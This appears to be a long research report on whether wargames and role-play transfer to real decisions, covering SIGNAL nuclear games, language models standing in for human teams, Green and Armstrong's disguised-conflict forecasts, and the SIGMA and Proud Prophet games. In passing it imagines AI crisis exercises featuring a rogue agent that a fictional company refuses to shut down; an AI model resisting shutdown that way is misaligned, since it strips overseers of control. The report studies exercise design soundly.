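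Players also changed the scenario to suit their own beliefs. A little over 30% of the teams whose briefing said they had no exploit wrote one into their second plan anyway. Others planned to patch a weakness that the briefing said they didn't know how to fix. American players struggled to see why a state would go to war over a semi-autonomous region, and focused on a port that only the background booklet mentions. Because the countries were invented, players couldn't rely on knowledge of a real dispute, but they still brought their own assumptions about how hacking works and what is worth fighting for.

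### Green, Purple and Orange

SIGNAL, the Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands, is a full wargame. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sandia National Laboratories, part of the US nuclear weapons complex, built it as both a board game and an online game. Three players run countries named Green, Purple and Orange for five rounds. They score points by building towns and bases, gathering resources and holding territory. In each round, they place tokens and face-down cards where they might act, which lets them threaten or bluff, and then decide which cards to play. Players can form and break alliances. Only Green and Purple have nuclear weapons.

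In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) analysed 425 online games with 1,275 players. In 209 games, Green and Purple had only high-yield nuclear weapons. In the other 216, they also had precise low-yield weapons and weapons that knock out infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. Strategists have argued since the 1950s over whether such weapons make nuclear war more likely because leaders would be less reluctant to use them, or less likely because an enemy would take the threat more seriously.

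The extra weapons made no detectable difference to how often players used nuclear weapons. Reddie and Goldblum's estimates imply a rate of about 73% of games with or without the extra weapons. The 425 games still leave a wide range of possible effects. If the rate without the extra weapons was 73%, the rate with them could plausibly have been from 64% to 81%.

The researchers also surveyed 208 people on a similar problem and got a different result. Respondents advised the leader of a fictional state through three crises. About a third of those with only high-yield weapons recommended using a nuclear weapon at some point, compared with almost two-thirds of those who also had the other types. But respondents could pick as many options as they liked, and the second group had more nuclear options to pick. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only people who ranked a nuclear option first, the shares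 were about 9% and 15%, a gap that could be due to chance. An official who read only the survey might have concluded that low-yield weapons double the danger, while one who read only the game results would have seen no danger from them.

SIGNAL uses invented countries because its designers wanted to see how players themselves respond to a strategic problem, not how they think a particular country would respond (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022, *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*). Lakkaraju and Reddie add in their slides that abstract countries reduce the impact of cultural stereotypes and role-playing. Most AI exercises depend on role-playing, because their players represent Washington, Beijing or a technology company.

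### Why one game had eight times as much nuclear use

Teams in the International Crisis Wargame used nuclear weapons in 9% of second scenarios, while players used them in 73% of SIGNAL games. Differences between the players may explain some of the gap, since some SIGNAL players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. But the games differ in so many other ways that it is impossible to say how much.

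Players in SIGNAL decide alone and compete for the highest score, and a high-yield weapon removes six hexagons from the map. Players in the International Crisis Wargame wrote about wanting to avoid civilian deaths, and they had colleagues who could stop them. One reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for trying to use nuclear weapons.

Rubel uses the term "game artifact" for a result that comes from a game's design rather than from the situation it represents. One common artifact is that players are more aggressive than they would be in a real war. Rubel gives three reasons: no lives are at stake, nobody on the front line complains about reckless orders, and nothing follows the last move. Reddie and Goldblum tested the third reason by discarding each game's final round. In games with only high-yield weapons, the share with nuclear use fell from 73% to about 61%, partly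 because a shorter game offers fewer chances to use them. Most of the aggression therefore had another cause.

### The argument in *Science*

In *Next-generation wargames* (*Science*, 2018), SIGNAL's designers argued that games designed as experiments could give researchers large datasets and replicable results. *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) explains what is wrong with the usual approach. A game that runs once has no control group, so nobody can say what caused its outcome. Running a series doesn't solve this if the organisers change the scenario along the way, as RAND did with Robot Insurgency. Umpires who decide what happens between rounds can also steer a game towards the result its sponsor wants. Goldblum and Reddie accept that such games are useful for teaching and for exploring a problem, but object to using them to answer specific questions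 about cause and effect.

Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues, a group that included RAND researchers, responded in the same journal with *Applying wargames to real-world policies* (2019). Their criticism, as Reddie and Goldblum describe it, is that people who have never been senior policymakers may be the wrong people to study for questions about international security.

This is a serious objection because repetition reduces only one kind of error. The error in a game's estimate has two parts:

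error = (players' true rate − real leaders' true rate) + chance

Running more games reduces the error from chance, but not the error from differences between the games and real decisions. With 425 games, the margin of error from chance on SIGNAL's 73% is only about four percentage points either way. But if real leaders in the same position would use nuclear weapons 1% of the time, that estimate is still far too high.

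Comparing two versions of a game, as the designers do, may not completely cancel out any excess aggression among Mechanical Turk players. These players already use nuclear weapons in three games out of four, so offering them a smaller warhead may not increase use much. The game could therefore miss an effect on leaders who are much more reluctant.

Rubel's essay, published 12 years before the exchange, helps show what each side gets right. Rubel calls knowledge from a wargame "indicative", meaning that it points to possibilities and possible causes, and people must judge whether these apply to a real situation. But some of what happens in a game is real, such as the communication between players who pass orders from separate rooms during a simulated war. Repeated runs of a simple game can also produce valid statistics about that game. By the same reasoning, the cabinet teams in the International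 Crisis Wargame had real arguments about a fictional weapon. Their plans are decent evidence of how similar groups reason when they hold such a weapon, but poor evidence of how a war would unfold, because nobody played Other State.

One run of a game can be enough to teach a rule that is the same outside the game. In a homeland security game that Rubel describes, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally, rather than just expect it to arrive.

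### Do experts decide differently?

In the broadest comparison, *Re-assessing Elite–Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer pooled 162 treatments from experiments on both political elites and ordinary citizens. He concluded that scholars exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Elites and the public often hold different opinions, but much of that gap comes from demographic differences such as age, sex and education rather than from expertise.

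SIGNAL's data are mostly consistent with this. Games with more players who had worked in national security, or who said they knew about nuclear issues, ended in nuclear use about as often as other games. The one clear exception was that each additional player with a national security background raised the odds that somebody used a high-yield weapon by about 40%. Reddie and Goldblum tested many such relationships, so one or two would probably look important by chance. The data are also a weak test of the critics' point, because few players who report a job in national security advise a president.

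A 2026 article in *International Organization* is based on an experiment in which 450 law students and lawyers interpreted an invented treaty on satellites rather than playing a crisis game. Canfil's *Supplementary Material for Convergent Flexibility* reports that about 41% of the participants were practitioners, who read the treaty as about as restrictive as the others did. The treaty's wording mattered far more than whether participants practiced law. Participants thought specific wording restricted a familiar technology but not a new one, while general wording restricted both. Canfil also told participants that relying on outside information would disqualify them, a rule that might have discouraged Schneider's teams from inventing an exploit had it applied to them.

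People with diplomatic or military experience seem much less willing than the public to use nuclear weapons. In a 2018 study of declassified records from about two dozen American games, Reid Pauly found that players with this experience were reluctant to use them, even against opponents without nuclear weapons. In a 2017 survey study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, most Americans approved of a nuclear strike on Iranian civilians if it would save 20,000 American soldiers.

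But Pauly's players argued in teams, while the survey respondents read a short text and answered alone. The International Crisis Wargame suggests that this difference matters, since its teams mostly avoided nuclear use even though many members had never worked in government. Kertzer's result is also largely about how much people's answers change when the scenario changes, not what their answers are to begin with. The same distinction mattered in the experiments on invented names.

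Relying only on senior people also causes problems. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave a finding more weight the more often it came up in different games. The same senior experts attended many of the games and tended to repeat their comments, so the organisation was partly counting the same opinions several times. The circle of AI policy experts is small, so an organiser who sees the same recommendation in five exercises should check how many people attended more than one.

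### Language models as players

Language models could in principle play a game thousands of times at little cost. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared them with 214 national security experts in a game that used real country names and involved a crisis near Taiwan between the United States and China. The experts formed 48 teams and advised the President on how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, they planned a response to China's reaction after the weapon misfired and caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia. Three OpenAI models simulated teams with similar backgrounds.

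GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. These counts overstate the agreement, because "about as often" means only that a statistical test found no difference, and a test with 48 human teams will miss moderate differences. On the other actions, the models had their own tendencies. For example, GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when its instructions included the President's priorities, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

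The models were worst at representing differences between people. Lamparth and colleagues told them that every player was a strict pacifist, or that every player was an aggressive sociopath, and neither description significantly changed the decisions. The simulated players also rarely disagreed with each other, even when told to.

Some human teams were consistently more aggressive than others. A team that acted aggressively in the first move had a 94% chance of acting aggressively in the second, compared with 65% for a team that had first tried to calm things down. The second crisis was the same whatever a team had done in the first, so the gap probably reflects real differences in outlook, though some teams may just have wanted to look consistent.

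All three models are now several generations old, and newer ones may argue more convincingly, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison before using current models in place of officials. In an article about Snow Globe, a system in which language models play wargames, CIA (2025) warns leaders against assuming that every AI problem has a purely technical solution, and emphasises people and AI working together.

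### Choosing players for an AI exercise

Players' job titles seem to matter least when organisers are testing whether changing one feature of a crisis changes people's decisions. Students and analysts could probably show whether a reporting law makes teams respond faster to a rogue agent, provided that organisers randomly assign enough teams to play with or without the law. Temperament and group setting matter more, because a cabinet that can overrule its most aggressive member behaves differently from a person playing alone.

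Players' expertise matters a great deal when the conclusion depends on facts outside the script. For example, a ministry lawyer can point out that the ministry lacks the legal power to shut down a data centre, which a room of students can't discover.

Schneider noticed a difference between South American officers and NATO players, which suggests that national or military background may also affect particular choices. Schneider and colleagues leave a detailed comparison by culture and expertise to future research, but other researchers may be able to start one from the team's published replication files without running another game.

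## Disguised real conflicts: can role-play predict decisions?

No cabinet has faced the crisis between Our State and Other State, so nobody can check whether the players decided as real leaders would. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, and Kesten Green, a New Zealand business researcher, got around this problem by using conflicts that had already ended. In their method, called simulated interaction, they disguised the names, had people act out the parties, and compared the players' decision with the real one. This is the most direct test of transfer in this field because the real outcome is known.

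### A water dispute, from disguise to score

In 1975 Syria began filling the reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which reduced the flow to Iraq. Iraq depended on the river for almost all its water and threatened to bomb the dam. Both countries massed troops on their border, and Saudi Arabia called them together to look for a peaceful solution. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, turned the dispute into a test:

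1. Green wrote a description from a news archive and other published sources, gave the countries invented names (Syria became Midistan), and asked three experts to review it.
2. Each student received one role and read it before reading about the conflict. People interpret a case differently once they have a side in it.
3. The students met in character and improvised until they reached a decision or ran out of time.
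4. They then chose the outcome from a list: Iraq declares war, Iraq bombs the dam, or Syria releases more water. Groups that had run out of time chose what they thought would have happened.
5. Green scored a session as correct if it matched the real outcome, which was that Syria released more water.

Nine of the ten role-play sessions matched the actual decision. Among other students who read the same material and predicted the decision without role-playing, 51% were right. Six of eight game theorists, researchers who study strategic decisions mathematically, were also right. A random guess would be right a third of the time. The gap between nine out of ten and six out of eight could easily be due to chance, so this dispute alone doesn't show that role-play predicts decisions better than experts do.

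### Results across the conflicts

The case for role-play rests on its record in forecasting several conflicts. Armstrong's *Role Playing* (2001) reported the early results, and Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) added more conflicts and the game theorists' forecasts. The table gives the share of correct forecasts, averaged across conflicts, with the number of forecasts in brackets. In the role-play column, each forecast is normally one group's decision.

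| Study | Conflicts | Role-play | Unaided judgment | Game theorists | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, 2001 | 5 | 56% (143) | 16% (172) | not tested | 25% |
| Green, 2002 | 6 | 64% (158) | 28% (207) | 37% (99) | 27% |
| Green, 2005 | 8 | 62% (105) | 31% (354) | 31% (101) | 28% |

Green's studies reuse many of Armstrong's results, so these are not three independent confirmations. The conflicts include a sit-in by Dutch artists who wanted government support, a pay dispute in American football, a plan to sell home appliances through supermarkets, a nurses' strike and a corporate takeover. In the 2005 study, role-play predicted all eight conflicts more accurately than the game theorists did. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 256 tries.

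Few people expect this result. Green asked 77 academics, students, police educators and others with an interest in conflicts to guess how accurate each method would be. Their median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play.

The most useful figure for organisers may be that a single role-play session was wrong 38% of the time, even with a real conflict, an accurate description and a short list of options. The most common result for each conflict was right in seven of the eight. Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, half of them using a second description of the same conflict, and more if the results differ. RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times, and the leaders at The Hague played their scenario once.

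A correct forecast can also go unused. After New Zealand split up its state electricity company, executives at a new private competitor, Contact Energy, role-played the managers of the rival generators. They ignored the result because it was so far from what they expected. A Contact manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". This is one manager's recollection, and nobody scored the forecast against what happened.

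### Objections and replies

Commentators on Green's first study objected that six conflicts were too few. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) responded by recalculating the results with one conflict left out at a time. Role-play was still correct 56% to 69% of the time, and game theorists 22% to 33%. Others suggested that game theory might suit different kinds of conflict, so Green added three of the kinds game theorists had tried to predict, including the Euphrates dispute. The game theorists did better on these, at 39%, but role-play reached 63%. Green still calls eight conflicts a small sample.

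The choice of conflicts is a more serious problem. Armstrong concedes that researchers may pick cases because the outcome would surprise experts. This seems to have happened in his own study, since people using unaided judgment did worse than random guessing in four of his five conflicts, which is unlikely unless the evidence pointed away from what actually happened. Both researchers found that role-play's advantage was about the same for easy and hard conflicts. That is reassuring about the conflicts they chose, but it can't show how role-play would do on ordinary disputes that nobody found interesting enough to write up.

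Players also chose from a closed list that contained the right answer or something close to it, and organisers of a real crisis exercise have no such list. Green drew up most of the lists after the conflicts were over, and deciding which option was correct sometimes took judgment. In the football dispute, Green counted a strike that lost "half or more" of the season's games as the right answer. The strike lost seven of the season's sixteen games, so a stricter scorer might have chosen the option for a shorter strike.

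Green responded by asking five people to rate, from 0 to 10, how useful each option would have been as a forecast. Role-play averaged 6.6, game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on the strict scoring, though for three conflicts, including the Euphrates, most raters thought no option fully matched what had happened.

Most of the players were students, which Armstrong argues put role-play at a disadvantage because some may not have taken it seriously. Green also had two groups of experienced negotiators, managers and mediators role-play the nurses' strike. Neither group reached an agreement in the time available, but both picked the real outcome when asked how their talks would have ended. Two groups are too few to settle the question, and a pay dispute is easier for an outsider to understand than a crisis that depends on emergency law or the security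 of an AI model.

The evidence also comes from a very small group of researchers. When reviewers worried that the researchers' expectations had influenced the participants, Armstrong argued that such effects are weak and invited someone who believed in game theory to repeat the study. But Armstrong had developed the method, collected much of the data, and told Green before the reviews were in that the *International Journal of Forecasting* would accept the paper if Green answered any substantive concerns. Armstrong discloses this, explaining that he expected reviewers to reject surprising results. Even so, a replication by a sceptic would be stronger evidence than another study by either of them.

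### Acting a role and thinking about it

Perhaps the players did better only because their roles made them consider the other side. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested this by asking people to think through how each party would see the conflict, without acting it out. Across nine conflicts, 27 students at a naval postgraduate school, classed as experts in the study, predicted the decision correctly 31% of the time, and 103 undergraduates did so 33% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 28%, and groups that acted out the same conflicts scored 60%.

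Green and Armstrong conclude that role-play is accurate because the groups interact, and that thinking hard is not enough. AI exercises in which everybody plays the same government lack that interaction. In RAND's Two Moonshots, for example, the players advise the American President and the script determines what China does. When they discuss how Beijing would respond to a threat, they are doing what the naval students did, and there is little reason to expect their predictions to be much better.

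Intelligence Rising does have live opponents, but it has four teams and covers at least a decade. Role-play seems to lose its advantage as the number of parties grows. Washington and Lee University has run mock party conventions since 1908 to predict presidential nominees, with students playing states and interest groups. Armstrong could compare the conventions with opinion polls for twelve contests up to 1984, and each method picked eight winners.

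Role-play can match a real decision even when participants play only one side of the conflict. Armstrong asked groups to play the directors of Upjohn, a drug company, after American regulators had recommended withdrawing one of its drugs, Panalba. None of the 83 groups, from 12 countries, withdrew it. About three-quarters decided to keep selling it and fight the regulators, as Upjohn did. When Armstrong asked 71 people what they would do individually, without a role, only 2% chose to keep selling it and fight.

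The Panalba groups show that a person's private opinion can be a misleading forecast. Assigned roles reproduced some of the pressure that real directors faced, so an exercise may not need real names to create that pressure. But role-play was no better than game theorists at predicting Upjohn's decision. The game theorists were right 84% of the time, perhaps because a company defending its profits behaves much as their theory assumes.

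### July 1914 in disguise

Charles and Margaret Hermann had tried a more ambitious version decades earlier. *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (Hermann and Hermann, 1967) describes two runs at Northwestern University in the summer of 1961, funded by a US Navy contract. Students played the leaders of five great powers in the weeks before the war. The Hermanns used the Inter-Nation Simulation, a model of world politics in which players run invented states, and added disguised versions of the diplomatic messages of 1914.

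The Hermanns chose the cast carefully. France's acting foreign minister in July 1914 was new to diplomacy, so they used his chief adviser, Philippe Berthelot, instead. For Austria-Hungary they chose the army chief, Conrad, partly because the emperor was old and ill and partly because more had been written about Conrad. They drew up personality sketches from historical sources, but no second person checked the coding, and they called the traits tentative.

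The Hermanns compared the students with the leaders of 1914 in several ways, including the hostility in their messages. They also asked the students to draw maps of their world. Students who had come to see the world as the real leaders did might have drawn allies close together and enemies far apart, but the results were ambiguous. The simulation had no geography of its own, a large omission for a crisis in which armies planned around railways and borders.

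The simulation left out Serbia, where the crisis began. When the political scientist Dina Zinnes added Serbia to the historical data from 1914, one statistical pattern that had held for the five great powers was no longer significant. A designer who simplifies a real crisis can therefore change the pattern that the players are supposed to match.

The disguise only partly worked. Afterwards, the Hermanns gave players a list of historical events and asked which the simulation resembled. Many ticked the First World War, but most ticked several events, so it is unclear whether they had recognised 1914 or just a crisis between hostile alliances. Six of the nine messengers, who carried notes between the teams and saw more of the simulation than the players did, also noticed the resemblance. Near the end of one run, a messenger seems to have hinted at it to several players.

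Nobody asked the players when they had recognised July 1914, so the Hermanns couldn't tell whether recognising it changed the players' decisions. A student who recognises the crisis may work to prevent a war, or may start one because that is what happened, and either would spoil the test. Green was later stricter and excluded anyone who correctly identified a conflict.

The Hermanns present their work as a trial of a way to evaluate simulations, not as proof that their simulation was valid. They are right to, because two runs can't show how often the simulated crisis leads to war, and the real crisis happened only once. A simulation that reached war in half its runs might be a good model of a crisis that could have gone either way.

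### Why an invented AI crisis is different

Designers who disguise a past conflict start with facts they didn't choose. For a conflict over an investment decision at British Steel, Green worked from a television documentary and had a professor who had worked at the company check the description. For a dispute over one employee's pay, he interviewed the three main people involved, who corrected his drafts. Changing the names left the money, the history and the grievances in place. Upjohn refused to answer Armstrong's questions, so he made up some details to show how extreme the case was, but a real board had still faced the central decision.

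The designer of a fictional AI crisis has to invent the facts as well as the names. If the fictional company Merrow Labs refuses to shut down its agent, it can do so only because the designer gave it the means to refuse. Nobody can interview its directors, and there is no real outcome to score the players against. Simulated interaction's 62% accuracy on disguised real conflicts is therefore weak evidence of how well an AI exercise predicts real decisions.

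Even that figure may overstate the method's accuracy. Green knew how most of the conflicts had ended when he chose which facts to include in the short descriptions, and he could easily have favoured the ones that turned out to matter. The results don't obviously show such a bias. For the football and nursing disputes, the researchers listed the possible outcomes beforehand, and role-play was right 60% and 82% of the time, no worse than in the others. But these are only two cases, and someone describing an unfolding crisis has to guess which facts will matter.

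Green also came close to testing the effect of fictional names. His description of the nurses' strike used real names until a participant withdrew because he didn't want to play a real person. Green then changed only the names of the people and organisations. Separate scores for the two versions would have provided a small experiment on the choice between real and fictional names, which designers of AI exercises also face, but he gives only a combined score of 18 correct groups out of 22.

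Organisers could apply the method to AI by disguising disputes that have already ended. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month, until OpenAI added age checks and explained more about how it used people's data. The dispute had two parties and a clear result, and ten groups could play it in an afternoon. People who work on AI policy would probably recognise it, so the players should come from other fields, and the organisers should ask them afterwards what it reminded them of, without offering a list.

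## Vietnam and nuclear war: the SIGMA games and Proud Prophet

Green and Armstrong scored role-plays against conflicts that had already ended, whereas officials played the Pentagon's SIGMA games before the real war. In the 1964 games, the players bombed North Vietnam but failed to make it give up. The United States began bombing it anyway in 1965. By contrast, Proud Prophet, a 1983 game about war with the Soviet Union, is famous for having changed American nuclear strategy, although nobody can check whether its outcome was realistic.

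### How the SIGMA games worked

The Pentagon ran ten SIGMA games on Southeast Asia between 1962 and 1967, all of them using real countries. The Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a panel discussion with historians, describes the procedure. The Blue team played the United States and South Vietnam. The Red team played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South. Some games added a Yellow team for China. The teams sent messages setting out their military and political moves, and a control group of experts decided what followed and asked for the next moves. Because the players' choices affected what happened next, SIGMA was a wargame in the full sense.

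In early 1964, U.S. officials were considering bombing North Vietnam to save the South. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, argued that a credible threat to the North's factories would make its leader, Ho Chi Minh, rein in the guerrillas. In March, President Lyndon Johnson ordered planners to be ready, on 30 days' notice, to begin "graduated overt military pressure" on the North.

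SIGMA I-64, played from 6 to 9 April, tested that idea. The archive's description of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* lists three teams of about 15 players, two moves and free adjudication, in which umpires use their own judgement instead of fixed rules. *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, an account of the period by the CIA officer Ford, adds that the players were mostly mid-level officers and that Blue included some firm believers in air power. Blue bombed heavily, but the North endured it and kept up its pressure on the South. Blue then had to either expand the war and risk bringing in China or back down and lose credibility.

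SIGMA II-64, in September, had far more senior players. Blue included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser; John McCone, the director of the CIA; General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and General Curtis LeMay, head of the Air Force. Harry Rowen, a Pentagon official, played Ho Chi Minh. Blue mined Haiphong harbour, wrecked the North's only machine-tool plant and destroyed every target on its original list. Red avoided fighting the Americans head-on, undermined the South Vietnamese government and kept sending men south. By the last day, Blue was planning landings in North Vietnam and faced a Chinese division in Laos, and its members disagreed about using nuclear weapons against China.

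Censors removed most of the players' names from the records. Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, puts Wheeler on the North Vietnamese side and calls him chief of staff of the Army. Wheeler had left that job in July, so Kempster may have confused him with his successor, General Harold Johnson, who did play on that side.

### How closely the games matched the war

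The main result held up well. The bombing campaign that began in March 1965, Rolling Thunder, did not make Hanoi give up, and North Vietnam sent more troops south, as Red had done in the game. The United States eventually had more than 500,000 troops in Vietnam and faced huge protests at home. Schneider and Ganz (2024) found in *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam* that the same broad lesson appeared throughout the series despite changes in scenario, rules and players. In the 1962 game on Laos, the Red team said that "our objective was to win even though it might take years", while Blue seemed to want only to avoid losing.

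The matching dates are much less impressive. According to the Hoover panel's introduction, the games anticipated that American marines would land at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, ten days before they really did. But the organisers, not the players, wrote that landing into the opening scenario of SIGMA II, which began on an imaginary 12 April 1965. The organisers knew Washington's contingency plans and kept the scenario close to them. The government also stayed close to those plans the following year, which is probably why the dates are similar.

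SIGMA II also got an important part of the real war wrong, since it ended with American air strikes on China, whereas the American and Chinese governments in fact avoided fighting each other directly. Anyone who took the whole game as a prediction would have expected a much larger war.

Officials could also see without a game that bombing would probably fail. In March 1964, before either game, Robert Johnson of the State Department led a small group of intelligence and policy officials in a paper study of Rostow's plan. After about two weeks they concluded that Hanoi cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about its factories and would respond to escalation by escalating. Intelligence officers then played on several of the SIGMA I teams, so the game did not independently confirm the study. The players were probably right because they knew a lot about Vietnam, and the game gave them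 a chance to act on that knowledge.

### Why the result did not change the decision

Schneider and Ganz report that McCone and George Ball, the undersecretary of state, both recorded losing confidence in bombing because of the games. Ball asked Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, why the government was contemplating air strikes "in the face of a recently played war game" that had shown they were ineffective. Two CIA officers who had played in SIGMA I wrote privately to McCone that the players had made "facile assumptions" about what bombing could achieve. Ford nevertheless concludes that the game apparently had no effect on planning, and that the real air campaign somewhat resembled Blue's. The historian and general H. R. McMaster, quoted in A Horse of Peas (2009), also thinks the series had no effect on American policy or strategy.

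Part of the explanation may be that the result never reached President Johnson, who made the decision. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that it got past Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence. McMaster told the Hoover panel that Johnson distrusted the advisers he had inherited from John F. Kennedy and made decisions with a handful of them over Tuesday lunches. But Bundy and McNamara were at those lunches and knew about the games, so this can't be the whole explanation. Senior officials also heard similar doubts from other sources. In October 1964 Ball wrote a 67-page critique of the bombing plans, which Rusk and Bundy dismissed as a diversion from the question of how to win. The same month Bundy's brother William, also a senior official, circulated a 42-page paper containing "all the apparent heresies" he could think of, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on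 Ball's critique.

Another explanation is that powerful players didn't believe the result. LeMay furiously claimed that SIGMA I had been rigged. Bundy and McNamara also criticized the games for giving too little weight to air power, and McNamara thought they put too much weight on human emotions and too little on calculations of damage.

The critics had a point. The umpires worked without fixed rules, and in SIGMA II they barred Red from bringing in Chinese troops and Blue from using nuclear weapons. The main dispute was whether bombing would break Hanoi's will, and in the game the Americans playing Hanoi decided this by their own judgement. LeMay could reasonably say that someone else playing Ho Chi Minh might have given in. He also wanted a sharp 16-day campaign against 96 targets, so he could blame the failure on gradual pressure. A result showing that slow bombing fails can be used to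 argue either for leaving Vietnam or for bombing harder. Still, LeMay's side offered no better evidence about Hanoi, and the intelligence officers who doubted the bombing had studied Hanoi professionally.

The explanation that fits most of the facts is that officials had already ruled out a negotiated settlement. Since March 1964, official policy had held that if South Vietnam fell, almost all of Southeast Asia would probably follow. Robert Johnson told Kempster that his report was read at the highest levels, but that policymakers felt they had no alternative because a settlement would very likely lead to an early communist takeover. Johnson's own group had been unable to suggest a strategy that would prevent one.

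To someone with that view, a game in which bombing fails is not a strong argument against bombing. Suppose an official thinks South Vietnam will certainly fall without air strikes and has a one in five chance of surviving with them. That official will choose the strikes unless failing after escalation seems much worse than failing without it. The games contained evidence that escalation could make failure worse, including the loss of credibility, the American troops and the protests, but it was easier to argue about whether bombing would work. Even the two CIA players didn't advise against attacking the North, but asked that the government understand beforehand what it might be getting into.

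SIGMA had most of the realism that AI exercises often lack. It used real countries and real plans, and by September some of the players were the officials who would make the decision. Using real names may improve a game's accuracy, but it doesn't make the result easier to accept.

### Proud Prophet

In June 1983 the Pentagon ran Proud Prophet, a game of war between NATO and the Soviet bloc. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose Iran game is described earlier in this report, usually gets the credit for designing it. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence, secretly took part, according to the website *Proud Prophet*.

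The popular account of Proud Prophet comes mainly from *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) by Paul Bracken, a Yale professor. In Bracken's account, the players tried strategies then under discussion, including launch-on-warning (firing as soon as sensors report an attack), demonstration strikes, limited nuclear war and attacks on the Soviet command. NATO's limited strikes did not stop the Soviet side, which replied with a massive attack, and half a billion people died. Bracken says the outcome shocked officials into abandoning these ideas.

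The declassified record supports much less. The Pentagon released part of the after-action report in 2012. The website attributes to that report a passage about the destruction of Paris, London and other cities and the deaths of half a billion people. The passage doesn't seem to be in the released text, and it closely resembles Bracken's description. If it comes from Bracken, he and the website count as only one source for the catastrophe.

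There are also reasons to doubt that the game ended ideas of limited nuclear war. President Reagan said in a radio address in April 1982, more than a year before the game, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". NATO kept the option of limited first use in its strategy until after the Cold War.

NATO was also still practising limited nuclear use five months after Proud Prophet. Unredacted's *The Able Archer 83 War Scare* (2013), drawing on the after-action report, describes how commanders in the exercise Able Archer 83 asked for a limited nuclear strike. When this failed to stop the enemy, they requested more strikes on the evening of 9 November, got approval the next afternoon and carried them out on the morning of the 11th. This is weak evidence against Bracken, because the exercise was meant to rehearse the procedure for releasing nuclear weapons, and planners had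 no reason to rewrite NATO doctrine for it.

Proud Prophet may still have made Weinberger more cautious, and it may have changed a secret war plan. For SIGMA, historians have a letter to Rusk in which Ball names the game and draws a conclusion from it. A similar document linking Proud Prophet to a change in strategy would greatly strengthen Bracken's case, but none seems to be public.

Nobody can test whether the escalation was realistic, because no nuclear war followed. The game ran once, with one set of players, and nuclear use in the repeated research games described earlier ranged from 9% to 73% of cases.

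### Levine, Schelling and Jones

In 1964, the year of the two most important SIGMA games, Robert Levine, Schelling and William Jones argued about crisis games in drafts sent through RAND's internal mail. Levine doubted that the games taught anything valid, while Schelling and Jones defended them. Levine thought the issues were still relevant in 1991 and republished the exchange in *Crisis Games 27 Years Later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991). A Horse of Peas (2007) quotes and summarises the main points.

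Levine made three objections:

1. Playing one plausible scenario makes it seem more probable than all the scenarios nobody played.
2. Games combine "ersatz history", an invented future, with "ersatz people", players who differ from the leaders they represent. Both introduce biases, so games are a poor source even of hypotheses.
3. Readers will take a game's result as evidence if the report lets them, even when it has no value as evidence.

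RAND's early games also suggest that outcomes depend on who plays. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) compares two sets of games from the 1950s. RAND's mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while its social scientists held back.

Schelling replied that a game with two separate teams can produce misreadings, bluffs, and failed threats that no analyst could produce alone, because neither team knows what the other is planning. A game can also show how obvious something is. He compared this to a face hidden in a picture: the artist can't judge how hard it is to find, because they can no longer look at the picture without seeing it. In a 1987 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020) discusses, he added that nobody, however rigorous, can list the things that would never occur to them.

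In answer to the charge of ersatz history, Jones suggested starting from today's newspapers and adding only tomorrow's equipment. He conceded that this was imperfect but said he could "think of worse procedures", such as refighting the last war.

The SIGMA games support Jones. Their scenarios extended the current situation by a few months, and the players' main finding was right. The games also weaken Levine's second objection, since Americans playing Hanoi predicted its determination better than most of the officials planning to bomb it. But players who know the other side well are better stand-ins than most, and no player in an AI exercise has spent years studying a rogue AI.

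The evidence for Schelling's defence is weaker. The 1962 Red team's contrast between winning slowly and not losing is the sort of insight he had in mind, because it came from people planning against an opponent. But Robert Johnson's group found the central weakness in the bombing plan without a game. SIGMA's main contribution was to make senior officials experience the failure themselves, which persuaded only some of them.

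Proud Prophet supports Levine's warning about misread results. People retelling the game have treated a single run of an invented war as proof that any limited nuclear strike leads to catastrophe. That conclusion may be right, and it is certainly the safer one to believe, but the game can't establish it. Levine's warning did not hold for SIGMA, where powerful readers rejected a result that deserved attention. He wrongly assumed that readers are generally credulous. They seem to believe some results and doubt others, and their existing views strongly influence which.

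### Being right and being heeded

Transfer can mean that a game's conclusions were right or that officials changed a decision because of them. The conclusions of the SIGMA games and Contact Energy's role-play were mostly right, but decision-makers did not act on them.

| Game | Was its conclusion right? | Did decision-makers heed it? |
|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, 1964 | Mostly right about bombing, wrong about war with China | Ball and McCone changed their views, but the policy went ahead |
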